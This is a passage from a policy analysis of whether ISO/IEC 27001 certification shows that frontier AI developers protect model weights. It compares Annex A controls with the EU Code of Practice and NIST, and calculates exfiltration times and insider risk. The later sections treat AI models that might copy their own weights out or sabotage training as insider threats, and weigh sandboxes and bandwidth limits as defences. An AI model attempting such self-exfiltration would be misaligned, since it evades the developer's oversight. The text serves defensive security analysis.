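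The audit report is likely to be more useful than the certificate. The contents page of the *Microsoft365 ISO Report*, from an audit of Microsoft's office software, lists the assessment's scope, the people who took part, and findings on the scope and the Statement of Applicability. With the equivalent report on a frontier developer, a regulator could check whether the auditor spoke to anyone who runs a training cluster. The developer's full scope document and its inventory of information assets would show more directly whether the certification covers model weights. If the inventory has no entry for checkpoints, the certificate is poor evidence that anyone is managing the risk to them.

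### When weights sit in another company's data centre

Developers rent much of their computing power. OpenAI says the infrastructure serving its products runs on cloud providers. Anthropic buys capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on Reuters.

The cloud provider's certificate and the developer's cover different things. The provider is normally responsible for the building, the machines and its own staff, while the developer decides who has accounts, what they may read and where the encryption keys are. In its guidance to Azure customers, Microsoft likewise separates "Microsoft-responsible controls" from the customer's own compliance. Unless, a small software company, states in its *Company policies* that running on Amazon's certified cloud does not make it "automatically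 certified by association".

If both certificates covered the same training run, the division would work. The trouble is that each has its own list of exclusions:

| Part of the system | Certificate that normally covers it | How it can end up outside both |
|---|---|---|
| Building, guards and power | Provider's | The site is too new to be on the provider's list |
| Servers and their maintenance | Provider's | The developer rents custom machines that are not among the listed services |
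| Accounts, permissions and keys | Developer's | The developer certified its products but not its training |
| Discarded drives | Provider's, under terms the developer agreed | The site is unlisted, and the developer assumes that the provider wipes them |

Suppose a developer with a product-only certificate trains a model at a certified provider's newest site, which the provider hasn't yet added to its list of certified sites. Both companies can truthfully show a valid certificate, but auditors may not have checked either the site's guards or the permissions on the checkpoint folder. Clause 4.3 requires each company to consider its dependence on the other only for activities within its own certificate's scope, and the training run is outside both scopes.

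The public record is thin on Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, which covers the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after technical problems in using it for Grok, a direct competitor of Anthropic's Claude. By November the agreements ran to 2029 and could cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion, according to Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, as summarised in 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). The weights of any model that Anthropic trains or runs there are on a rival's premises. SpaceX has named no ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, although its *Trust & Security* page describes full-time guards, layered access controls and constant monitoring at its data centres.

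Anthropic may well have negotiated strict protections, such as encryption that SpaceX cannot undo. Such contracts are confidential and can be stronger than anything a certificate requires. But a regulator could not learn from the two companies' public certifications who checks the hardware or who confirms that no weights remain on it when the lease ends. After an initial period, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

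### Why a product scope still counts for something

A model can answer customers' requests only if its weights are loaded on the machines that run it. The scope of a certificate for OpenAI's API therefore includes systems that hold live weights, even though the scope statement doesn't mention them. These copies of the weights are among the most exposed because the systems holding them must be connected, at least indirectly, to the internet. Defenders of product certificates can reasonably argue that the audit covers high-risk systems.

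They can add that companies rarely run two separate security programmes. The login system, staff vetting and incident response team that an auditor examines for the API probably serve the research division too. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses, lists customers' fine-tuned models among the things it protects and ISO/IEC 27001 among its certifications. So it isn't far-fetched to treat a service certificate as covering models.

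This argument is quite strong for a model already on sale with few copies elsewhere. It is weaker for a developer with checkpoints in several places, because a thief needs only one copy. RAND's list of attack techniques includes finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights, and an auditor who examines only the commercial service is unlikely to find one. Shared staff and login systems help less than they seem to, since research teams often need broader access than the people who run a finished product. The argument also doesn't apply to unreleased models, although the AI Act's recitals extend protection, where appropriate, to the whole lifecycle.

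### A scope statement written for weights

Nothing in clause 4.3 prevents a developer from starting with the weights instead of its products. The result might read like this:

> The information security management system covers all weights of [models], including checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and backups, from the start of training until the developer deletes the last copy. It includes the training clusters, checkpoint storage, research network, internal deployments and customer services that hold or process these weights. It includes every account, key, device and software tool that gives access to the weights, and all employees, contractors and AI agents with such access. It also includes every other system that can reach unencrypted weights. It applies at the sites in Appendix A, including data centres that other companies operate. Appendix B assigns each security task at those sites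 to the developer or the operator. The Statement of Applicability is version [number], dated [date].

A scope defined by product excludes a new research cluster until somebody decides to add it, whereas a scope defined by where the weights are held includes the cluster as soon as it receives a copy. Appendix B addresses the gaps between developer and provider by making it easy to spot tasks that nobody is named as responsible for. Existing certificates already use parts of this wording. Microsoft's certificate includes development, and OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 scope includes models. A regulator could also prescribe the scope instead of leaving it to each developer.

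Google's 2024 certificate gave the town or district of each of its data centres, so it evidently accepted the risk that a public list of sites might help attackers. A developer unwilling to take that risk could show the appendices only to regulators. Keeping the appendices current would be harder, because each new site would have to be added and eventually audited. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended several agreements between May and October 2026 alone.

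The most serious difficulty is the size of the scope. If hundreds of researchers can load checkpoints from their laptops, every one of those laptops and the software on it is in scope, and the audit might become unmanageable. The developer could reduce the scope by giving fewer people access and making them work through restricted tools, which RAND already expects at SL3.

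## Who decides which attackers and losses count

A developer could include every copy of its weights in the scope of its certificate and still plan only for ordinary criminals. The scope determines which information the management system protects. Under clauses 6.1.2 (risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (risk treatment), the developer chooses which attackers to plan for and how much protection is enough.

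### From risk criteria to acceptance

The developer first sets its risk criteria, including the conditions for accepting a risk and the rules for carrying out assessments, such as a five-point scale for likelihood. Repeated assessments must produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so a developer can't rate the same threat severe in one assessment and trivial in the next unless something has changed.

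The developer then identifies the risks to information within the scope and an owner for each. ISO/IEC 27005, the companion guidance (ISO/IEC, 2022), defines a risk owner as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. For the theft of weights, the owner might be the chief security officer or the head of research. The people whom a hostile government might harm with a stolen model have no authority over the developer's servers, so they cannot own the risk in this sense.

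Next, the developer assesses each risk's potential consequences and "realistic likelihood", and combines the two into a level of risk. It compares that level with its own criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

ISO/IEC 27005 lists options for treating a risk, some of which suit model weights badly. The developer could avoid the risk by not training the model, but training models is its business. It can't remove the source of the risk, which here is a foreign intelligence service. It can share the risk through insurance, but the insurer would only compensate the developer, not recover the weights. The remaining options are to make theft less likely, make it less harmful, or retain the risk "by informed decision".

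Under clause 6.1.3, the developer determines the controls it needs, completes its Statement of Applicability and writes a treatment plan. The risk owners then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

None of these steps names an attacker or sets a minimum strength of defence. The words "realistic" and "valid" come closest to a limit. A developer would have trouble defending a likelihood of zero for state theft to an auditor, but it could rate such theft as possible and the consequences as severe, record that preventing it would cost too much, and have the risk owner accept the risk. Anthropic's August risk report put states using new chains of zero-days outside the scope of the company's current safeguards. That report wasn't an ISO document, but a risk owner could accept the same exposure under clause 6.1.3.

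### What threat intelligence and ISO/IEC 27005 add

Control 5.7 in Annex A, threat intelligence, is the part of the standard most likely to lead a developer to consider states as attackers. It calls on organisations to collect and analyse information about threats. The detailed guidance is in ISO/IEC 27002, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27002:2022* (2022). It recommends gathering high-level information, such as "types of attackers", as well as details of attackers' tools and specific attacks, and using the results in risk management. Many organisations get their intelligence from government agencies or specialist firms.

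A developer that conscientiously gathers threat intelligence, as control 5.7 requires, will learn about state attackers, because any competent briefing on threats to frontier AI companies would cover them. It therefore has little excuse for not knowing about them. But the guidance on control 5.7 doesn't name states, and a developer can read a briefing about them without changing anything in response.

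The guidance is also poorly suited to this threat. It defines relevant intelligence as related to "the protection of the organization", so harm to outsiders is easy to overlook. It recommends putting threats in context, partly by considering how common they are in similar organisations. That works for ransomware, which hits thousands of companies, but it is little help to a developer assessing the risk of secret theft, because only a handful of developers are comparable.

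None of this guidance is compulsory. According to ISACA's *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 1*, a control may not apply if no risk, law or contract calls for it. An AI developer would struggle to justify excluding threat intelligence, but it has a lot of freedom in how to implement it.

ISO/IEC 27005 comes closer to making a developer consider states as attackers. PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022* explains that the guidance offers two ways to identify risks. An asset-based assessment examines assets, threats and vulnerabilities in detail, while an event-based one begins with the sources of risk and what they want to achieve. A team that starts from its servers might find forty weaknesses without considering who would spend €10 million to exploit one of them. If the team starts from who wants the weights, it will think of states almost immediately.

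France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, publishes a risk assessment method called *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019). In the second of its five workshops, an organisation identifies possible attackers and other origins of risk, pairs each with its objectives, and selects the most relevant pairs for further study. The French original (2018) describes the method as compatible with the standards in force, so a developer could use it inside an ISO/IEC 27001 programme. The developer would then have to write down who might want its weights and why, though it could still exclude states when selecting pairs.

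But a developer can obtain a certificate without using the French method or the event-based approach. ISO/IEC 27005 is guidance, and its annex on techniques, which covers risk sources, is informative, meaning it contains no requirements. Even if the annex gave intelligence services as an example, that would not oblige the developer to defend against them.

Some practitioners would harshly judge a developer that neglected state attackers. ISO27001security's commentary, *ISO/IEC 27005*, calls failing to prioritise the most significant risks a governance failure, "arguably negligence or mismanagement". But under ISO/IEC 27001, a risk is significant if it ranks high on the organisation's own criteria, and a developer can write criteria that rank a weight theft with serious harm to the public below a moderately expensive outage.

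### A theft that costs other people more

This can happen even when no one is careless. Suppose a developer estimates that a state has a 5% chance of stealing its weights each year. The theft would cost the developer €2 billion in lost business, legal bills and reputation. It would cost everyone else €50 billion, perhaps because the state uses the model for cyberattacks. A new security measure would cut the annual probability of theft to 2.5% and cost €300 million a year.

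| Per year | Developer | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the measure | €100 million | €2.5 billion | €2.6 billion |
| Expected loss with the measure | €50 million | €1.25 billion | €1.3 billion |
| Expected saving | €50 million | €1.25 billion | €1.3 billion |
| Cost of the measure | €300 million | None | €300 million |
| Net result | −€250 million | +€1.25 billion | +€1 billion |

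The developer would spend €300 million to save itself €50 million, so it rejects the measure. The measure is well worth its price if everyone's losses are counted. A developer can conform to ISO/IEC 27001 whether it buys the measure or rejects it, provided that it has followed the required steps and applied its own criteria.

The €50 billion is the figure most open to dispute, since nobody knows what a thief would do with a stolen frontier model. But the measure pays for itself once the total loss from a theft exceeds €12 billion, so an outside loss of just over €10 billion is enough to justify it. A fine or legal liability of more than €10 billion for losing the weights would make the measure worthwhile for the developer too. Insurance that covered most of the developer's €2 billion loss, at a premium that didn't depend on its security, would give the developer even less reason to pay for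 the measure.

The developer was free to count the €50 billion, because Clause 6.1.2 requires an assessment of the potential consequences without specifying for whom. But much of the surrounding guidance concerns harm to the organization itself. ISO/IEC 27005 defines a threat as something that can damage a system or harm "an organization". Under ISO/IEC 27002, a company can classify information by how much its compromise would affect the company. Consultants describe ordinary practice in the same way. According to IT Governance USA, risk assessments let companies balance spending on controls against the likely "business harm". A security manager who follows this advice would probably estimate the loss at €2 billion.

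ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is more explicit. Its risk assessment clause, also numbered 6.1.2, has a similar structure but requires organisations to assess the potential consequences "to the organization, individuals and societies" (quoted from the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, 2023). A developer that had identified theft as a risk to its AI objectives would therefore also have to consider the harm to society.

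That would be progress, because somebody would have to record the harm, but it wouldn't necessarily change the decision. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation still sets its own criteria, and its own management accepts the remaining risk. The developer in the example could enter the €50 billion in its assessment and still reject the measure.

### Rating an attack that nobody has seen

The 5% in the example is also invented, and a real developer would struggle to find a better number. A large company can estimate the likelihood of laptop theft by counting last year's cases, but no frontier developer has a useful count of successful thefts by states. ISO/IEC 27005 allows an organisation to determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively", in words or in figures.

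A developer can infer little about its risk of theft from its own clean record. If the true probability is 5% a year, it still has a 77% chance of going five years without a theft, compared with 95% if the probability is 1% a year. Five years without a theft is therefore only slight evidence for the lower figure. The evidence is weaker still if the developer might not notice a theft. If it would detect only half of them, it has an 88% chance of finding none in five years, even at 5% a year. Other companies' records don't help much either, because most attacks of this kind stay secret, according to RAND's experts.

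Expert judgement, including RAND's feasibility scores, can partly fill the gap. But those scores apply to an operation already under way, while a yearly likelihood also depends on whether a state launches one. ISO/IEC 27005 recommends a broader review of the risk assessment when assets and threats change, so a developer should probably revisit its estimate with each major model.

Simple risk scales can hide the most important differences between losses. Suppose a company scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as a trivial nuisance that happens every week (5 × 1). If the top consequence band begins at €500 million, losses of €2 billion and €52 billion also get the same consequence score. The assessment can still be consistent and comparable from year to year.

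In the example, the measure is worth its cost if the yearly probability of theft is above about 1.2% when everyone's losses are counted, but only above 30% when the developer's alone are counted. If the probability is between those figures, a better estimate of it wouldn't settle whether to adopt the measure, because the two calculations differ over whose losses to include. Below 1.2%, the developer would be right to refuse on either calculation. A developer that wants to avoid the expense therefore has a reason to prefer a low estimate, and others have few facts with which to refute it.

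### How far clause 4.2 reaches

An organisation can use Clause 4.2 to bring outsiders' losses into its management system. The clause requires it to determine which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address. ISO/IEC 42001 defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected (ISO/IEC, 2023). Management system standards share this definition, which covers a hospital that a state attacks using a stolen model.

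The developer would still decide whether the hospital is relevant to its management system, and the hospital would need a requirement as well as a potential loss. The hospital's managers have probably never told an AI company how to guard its weights, but they might reasonably expect it to guard them well. That expectation could count as a requirement, because the definition includes expectations that are "generally implied". But the developer also chooses which requirements to address. Consulting the hospital wouldn't oblige the developer to share the decision, since ISO/IEC 27005 describes consultation as "an input to decision making, not joint decision making".

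Legal requirements carry more weight. Under a note to clause 4.2, interested parties' requirements can include laws, regulations and contracts. Clause 5.2 requires top management to adopt a security policy committing the organisation to satisfy applicable requirements. If the model is within the certificate's scope, a developer could hardly leave out its duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection.

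The word "adequate" leaves the developer to judge how much protection is enough. It might conclude in good faith that adequate protection means stopping criminals and insiders, and assess its risks on that basis. The European Commission could disagree, and the certification auditor would find nothing in ISO/IEC 27001 that settles the dispute. A law that specified the attackers would give the developer a definite requirement to include in its risk criteria.

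A contract could achieve something similar. A defence ministry buying access to a model might insist on protection against foreign intelligence services, and a developer that signed would have to manage that obligation. But customers mostly negotiate about their own data and the service they use, and they have little reason to pay to protect an unreleased model they may never buy.

### The case for a neutral standard

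Defenders of ISO/IEC 27001 can reasonably argue that it should not specify attackers, because the same text has to work for a dental practice, a bank and a frontier AI developer. Almost no dentist would adopt the standard if it required protection against the most capable states. But if it named only criminals, a frontier developer could treat that as permission to defend only against them. A list of attackers would also go out of date. The committee finished the current edition in 2022, when hardly anyone outside the field was worrying about stolen model weights.

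According to the introduction to IEC's edition, people can use the standard to assess an organisation's ability to meet its "own information security requirements". That wording is fairly clear, and a reader who takes a certificate as proof of protection against spies has misunderstood it.

Neutrality also means that the standard sets no upper limit, since controls can come "from any source". If a developer writes in its risk assessment that a leading state may mount a top-priority operation to copy its next model, and adopts a criterion that forbids it to retain that risk, clause 6.1.3 requires it to determine all the controls needed to treat the risk. It could take many of them from the draft SL5 standard, including the physical limit on outgoing data. For each security objective, clause 6.2 would require the developer to decide what to do, with what resources, by when and who is responsible.

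An SL5 programme would also need the kind of management that ISO/IEC 27001 requires. It would run for years and involve builders, chip suppliers and staff vetting, and even very good technical measures could fail if nobody were responsible for maintaining them. RAND's framework also leaves developers to choose which security level to meet, so it seems unfair to criticise only ISO/IEC 27001 for leaving the choice open.

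Defenders can add that a standards committee shouldn't make this choice, because how much a company must spend to protect other people from a €50 billion loss is a political question. Governments have the authority to answer it, and under clause 4.2 an organisation can bring their answer into its management system.

This is a convincing defence of the standard, but it doesn't make the certificate good evidence of protection against state attackers. A developer can use ISO/IEC 27001 whether it sets out to stop states or decides not to try, and it can earn the same certificate either way. Adding more optional controls or guidance won't change this, because developers would still have no obligation to defend against states.

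ISO/IEC 27001 could easily require every organisation to determine whether theft by states is a relevant issue, as ISO/IEC 42001 already does for climate change. A dental practice could deal with the question in a minute, while a frontier developer would have to reach a position that an auditor could ask about. The developer could still conclude that the threat was relevant and accept it, so ensuring a minimum level of defence would take a stronger rule.

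Even without such a rule, a regulator can learn more from the paperwork behind a certificate than from the certificate. Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 require the developer to keep documented information about its risk assessment and treatment. A regulator could ask for the acceptance criteria, the entry for theft of weights by a state, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. If there is no entry for theft by a state, the developer has probably never used its certified system to decide whether to defend the weights against states.

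## The standard's controls applied to model weights

A developer that has decided to defend its weights against serious attackers still has to choose the defences. Annex A lists 93 controls, which ISO (2022) describes as "generic information security controls". Most are a single sentence long, and the companion standard ISO/IEC 27002 takes 152 pages to explain how to implement them. An organisation that adopts a control has to do what Annex A requires, but it doesn't have to follow the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002.

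The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is far more specific about weights. It lists security measures in a five-part appendix. Appendix 4.1 covers ordinary company security. Appendix 4.2 protects copies of unreleased weights in storage, in transit and in use, and Appendix 4.3 limits the people and software that can reach them. Appendix 4.4 deals with insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out or sabotage training. Appendix 4.5 covers testing, monitoring and incident response. Every entry pairs an objective with a measure. For example, the measure for "accountability over all copies" of the weights is a secure register of where the copies are.

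The table compares ten aims from the Code with the nearest controls in Annex A, as explained in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of ISO/IEC 27002. "Specific" means the ISO text describes much the same measure as the Code. "Generic" means it covers the aim but leaves the measure or its strength to the organisation, and "absent" means it does not cover the aim.

| Aim | Measure in the Code | Nearest ISO control | What the ISO text asks for | Match |
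|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register every copy | Secure list of all devices and locations that store weights | 5.9 Inventory | A list of information and related assets, with owners, in suitable detail | Generic |
| Notice copying to unmanaged devices | Managed access to every device that stores weights, with alerts | 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Measures against leaks, such as watching file transfers and portable drives | Generic |
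| Encrypt in storage and transit | At least 256-bit security, with keys in a dedicated security chip | 8.24 Use of cryptography | Rules for using cryptography and managing keys | Generic |
| Decrypt only in memory | Decryption for legitimate use only, never onto a disk | 8.10 Information deletion | Deletion of information that nobody needs any longer | Absent |
| Protect weights during use | Confidential computing, as appropriate | 8.24 Use of cryptography | Rules that need not cover data in use | Absent |
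| Control physical access | Entry for required staff only, regular inspections | 7.2 Physical entry, 7.6 Working in secure areas | Entry controls, supervised visitors, inspections of empty rooms | Specific |
| Limit interfaces and output rates | Authorisation of necessary people and software only, code reviews, rate limits | 8.3 Information access restriction | Access limits that follow the organisation's own policy | Generic for access, absent for rates |
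| Screen staff | Background checks on people who have or might gain access | 6.1 Screening | Checks before and during employment, in proportion to the risk | Specific |
| Contain models that might copy themselves out | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines | 8.22 Segregation of networks | Separation of groups of users, services and systems | Absent |
| Attack the defences as a test | Frequent red-teaming | 8.29 Security testing | Security tests while developing and accepting systems | Generic |

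The two specific matches cover physical access and staff vetting. Organisations have long done both, and locks work the same way whatever they protect. Most of the absent measures address something unusual about AI. For example, model weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars have to stay unencrypted in memory all day, and a model might try to copy its own weights out.

The asset inventory in control 5.9 resembles the Code's register but can be much less complete. The guidance on the control allows an organisation to choose how detailed its inventory is, and accepts that it isn't feasible to list some short-lived assets, such as virtual machines (simulated computers that may exist for only a few hours). A developer could therefore leave out a virtual machine that stored a checkpoint on its disk for an afternoon. The Code's register would have to include that machine, because it covers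 all devices and locations where weights are stored. The guidance on control 5.10 partly makes up for this gap by recommending that temporary copies get protection consistent with that of the original.

### What the ordinary controls stop

Generic controls address many of the ways a company could lose its weights. Suppose an engineer copies a checkpoint to a personal laptop to finish an experiment. Under control 5.10, the company needs rules for handling such files. Tools recommended under control 8.12 can block the transfer or raise an alert. If the engineer later resigns, the guidance on control 5.11 recommends preventing unauthorised copying during the notice period.

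A criminal who has bought an employee's password faces several of these controls too. The guidance on control 8.9, which covers system configuration, recommends having few administrator accounts, switching off unnecessary services and changing default passwords immediately. Other controls deal with secure logins, software updates and monitoring, and none of these measures requires any knowledge of model weights.

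Control 8.10 helps with the forgotten copies that RAND warns about, because the guidance recommends deleting "obsolete versions, copies and temporary files wherever they are located". The guidance also recommends recording each deletion and getting evidence of deletion from suppliers. A developer that rents a rival's data centre would want that evidence when the lease ends.

Appendix 4.1 of the Code has four objectives: keeping intruders off the network, reducing the risk from phishing, controlling portable drives and malware, and updating software. Annex A has controls for all four. The Code is more prescriptive in places. For instance, it specifies a "zero trust" architecture, in which systems check every request, even one from inside the company's network. But a developer with a well-run ISO programme would probably have done most of the work for Appendix 4.1 already.

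These measures also resemble much of what RAND expects at SL1 and SL2, the levels meant to stop amateurs and professional opportunists. They matter against states as well, because an intelligence service that can get in with a reused password doesn't need to use a secret hacking tool. A developer would therefore be making a mistake if it neglected generic controls in favour of specialised hardware. But a state has the resources to try harder methods once the easy ones are blocked.

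### Weights in use

Encryption does not protect model weights while the model is running. AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run models, need the weights unencrypted to calculate at a useful speed. A developer can therefore encrypt its weights in storage and in transit and still have readable copies in its accelerators' memory, and a popular model may be running on thousands of accelerators at once.

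Each accelerator sits inside an ordinary computer called the host, which sends it work and collects the results. If the accelerator lets the host read its memory, anyone who controls the host may be able to copy the weights, such as an administrator at the cloud provider or an intruder who has stolen the administrator's password.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent the host from reading data on the accelerator. When the accelerator starts, it measures the software that controls it and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. The developer's key server checks the signature and the measurements, a step called attestation, and releases the decryption key only if both are correct. Thiergart and colleagues also specify that the accelerator must block the host's access to its memory before it decrypts anything, and must finish encrypting its output before it restores access.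 Otherwise the host could briefly read the data.

Annex A doesn't specifically mention protecting weights in memory while a model is running. Control 8.24 requires rules for the effective use of cryptography, but a developer could write rules that cover disks and networks and leave out memory. Control 8.12 does apply to systems that "process" sensitive information, so an auditor might ask what protects the weights while the model is running. The developer could reply that only four administrators can log in to the hosts. Restricting access reduces the risk, but it fails if an attacker steals one of the four accounts.

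The Code's rule about decrypting only in memory closes a related gap. Loading a terabyte of weights takes time, so an engineer might keep an unencrypted copy on each server's own drive to speed up restarts. Under the Code, the developer should never create that copy, whereas control 8.10 only calls for deleting it once nobody needs it, which could be the day the developer retires the model.

The control is missing partly because ISO published the current edition in early 2022, when accelerators with confidential computing were only just coming to market. The technology still has weaknesses, and Samwald and colleagues require it only "as appropriate", so a developer that signed the Code might argue that it isn't ready. To address this uncertainty, Thiergart and colleagues have developers test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that the host cannot read the accelerators'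 memory and that the accelerators reject unsigned software. They also point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that protects data without trusting the host's main processor.

### How fast weights could leave

The time needed to copy a model over a network depends on three numbers:

time in seconds = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ bits per second

A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte. Copying them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days. A thief who can first compress the weights to 4 bits each would halve these times, often with little loss of model quality.

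| Outgoing speed | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

A slow connection gives the security team more chances to notice a theft. Suppose the team reviews its network traffic once a week and has a 10% chance of spotting a theft in progress each time. If the theft takes two hours, it will probably be over before the next review. If it takes 93 days, the team gets 13 reviews and has about a 75% chance of noticing it, assuming the reviews are independent.

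Control 8.12 requires "data leakage prevention measures" on systems that handle sensitive information, but sets no limit on how fast information can leave. One developer might install software that scans emails and blocks USB drives, while its training cluster keeps a 1-gigabit-per-second outside connection. Another might build hardware that limits data leaving the cluster to 1 megabit per second. Both could truthfully record the control as implemented. Advisera, a consultancy, suggests documenting the control through an information classification policy, security procedures for the IT department and a general IT security policy. A developer could write all three documents without measuring the speed of any connection.

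The guidance mostly addresses ordinary office data. Its examples of sensitive information are personal data, pricing models and product designs, and one of its examples of a leak is an employee copying database entries into a spreadsheet. Software that prevents such leaks often relies on recognising the content, so a thief can defeat it by first encrypting the weights, which makes them look like random data. Encryption doesn't defeat a bandwidth limit, because the limit applies whatever the content is.

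Control 8.12 is where ISO/IEC 27002 comes closest to addressing the threat from intelligence services. The guidance recommends considering protection against "the intelligence actions of an adversary" seeking information of interest for espionage, including geopolitical and scientific secrets. It suggests deceiving the adversary, for example by planting false information or setting up decoy systems. A developer could apply this to weights by storing a worthless model under an attractive name, which a thief on a slow connection might spend three months copying. But this part of the guidance doesn't include a bandwidth limit to slow the copying, and a developer is free to ignore the suggestion about decoys.

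A low limit on outbound data is harder to use when the developer serves customers. A service that produces 3 million tokens a second needs a connection of about 100 megabits per second. A thief who took over that whole connection could copy the weights in 22 hours, but customers would notice that the service had stopped. A thief who used only 1% of the capacity to avoid attention would need 93 days. A limit is still worth having on a busy service, but the developer also has to look for small, persistent flows of data that don't correspond to customers' requests.

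The limit must also apply to all connections combined, because ten connections of 1 megabit per second each would let a thief finish in about nine days. None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, since a one-terabyte drive fits easily in a pocket. The ISO guidance is useful again here, because control 7.2 recommends inspecting people's belongings when they enter and leave.

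The Code doesn't set a speed limit either. It gives "output rate limiting" as an example of how to make interfaces safer, and lets the developer choose the rate. No single limit would suit every model, because a model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as long to copy at the same speed. A regulator could instead set a minimum time for copying the weights and let the developer calculate the speed limit. For a 1-terabyte model and a minimum of one year, the total outgoing speed would have to stay below about 0.25 megabits per second.

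### Insiders, including models

Annex A is strongest on hiring. Control 6.1 requires background checks on all candidates before they join and on an ongoing basis, in proportion to the risk and the information they will handle. The guidance covers references, qualifications and independent proof of identity, with credit or criminal record checks for critical roles. Contractors are screened too. If a check is late, the company can postpone the start date or restrict the person's access. The Code's rule on background checks is narrower and applies to staff and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that control that access.

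But screening mainly examines a person's past. An intelligence service can choose a recruit with a clean record, or approach someone who has already worked at the company for two years. Repeated checks might reveal a conviction or a large debt, though probably not a threat against a relative.

The number of people with access may therefore matter more than the quality of the checks. Suppose that each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of working for a hostile state, independently of the others. These are invented figures, but they show how the risk accumulates:

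| People who can copy the weights | Chance each year | Risk that at least one works for a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% each | 18% |
| 200, with screening twice as good | 0.05% each | 10% |
| 20 | 0.1% each | 2% |

Cutting access from 200 people to 20 helps much more than making the checks twice as good. The Code requires developers to limit the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, meaning software designed to make copying difficult. Developers must also recheck at least every six months which people and programs need access. Controls 8.2 and 8.3 also require a company to restrict access, but the company writes its own policy, which could allow access to all 200 people.

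Requiring two people to approve a sensitive operation would reduce the risk further, because a spy would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. Control 5.3, on segregation of duties, could lead a developer to adopt this rule for exporting weights. NIST's version, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, explicitly requires two authorised people for the actions an organisation selects, and its discussion suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

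The Code also calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing". For example, a company might have someone pose as a headhunter and ask employees for confidential files, to see whether they report it. Annex A includes a channel for reporting suspicious events (control 6.8) and a disciplinary process (6.4), but no integrity testing.

Another gap is that Annex A covers screening, reporting and monitoring in separate controls, so an organisation can implement all of them without combining the results. For example, the personnel department may know that an engineer is in a bitter dispute with a manager, while the security team knows that the same engineer has started browsing checkpoint folders at night. Neither fact is alarming alone. NIST's control on insider threat programmes requires a team from several disciplines, and the accompanying discussion recommends bringing technical and non-technical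 information together, because disgruntled behaviour often precedes some kinds of insider crime. There are serious reasons for caution, though. NIST acknowledges that using personnel records this way could raise significant privacy concerns, and the ISO guidance on data leakage advises companies to consider the legal problems of monitoring staff before they start.

An AI agent with access to a developer's systems might try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. The Code treats this as an insider threat and calls for sandboxes, which are closed environments where a model can run programs without reaching anything else. Checking references and criminal records doesn't help against this threat. The stated purpose of control 8.12 includes preventing extraction of information "by individuals or systems", which is broad enough to cover an AI agent, and separating networks under control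 8.22 could help contain one. But a developer can meet both controls without considering whether its model might try to copy its own weights.

Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but the first draft of their SL5 standard, like ISO/IEC 27001, contains no measures designed specifically for them. They expect defences against states to overlap substantially with defences against misaligned models. For example, a bandwidth limit slows outgoing data whether a spy or the model is sending it.

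### What mappings to NIST's controls reveal

Companies that follow one security standard often check how much of another they already meet by using a mapping, a table that pairs each control in one with similar controls in the other. The draft SL5 standard builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of controls, so mappings between ISO/IEC 27001 and that catalogue give a rough idea of what a certified developer would still need for high security.

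*NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 vs ISO 27001:2022*, from the compliance vendor The Art of Service, finds support in ISO/IEC 27001 for 163 of 300 NIST controls (54%), and support in NIST's catalogue for 79 of the 93 Annex A controls (85%). Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage* gives almost the same figure for NIST's coverage of ISO/IEC 27001, an average of 84.5% across 117 ISO clauses and controls. A company that has implemented the NIST catalogue has therefore covered most of the subjects in ISO/IEC 27001, but a company with an ISO certificate may have covered only about half of those in the NIST catalogue.

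Many of the unmatched NIST controls have little to do with stealing weights. Some of them do matter, though. A separate table from Open Security Architecture has no ISO counterpart for these seven, all of which the draft SL5 standard uses:

| NIST control | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| IA-3 | Devices that prove their identity before connecting |
| PM-12 | An insider threat programme |
| PS-2 | A risk rating for every job |
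| SC-29 | A variety of technologies, so that one flaw does not defeat them all |
| SI-7 | Detection of unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information |
| SR-9 | Protection of equipment against tampering |
| SR-10 | Inspection of equipment for signs of tampering |

Hardware is the most obvious gap. If an attacker altered an accelerator before delivery, even careful access policies might not protect the weights. The personnel controls also matter, for the reasons given above.

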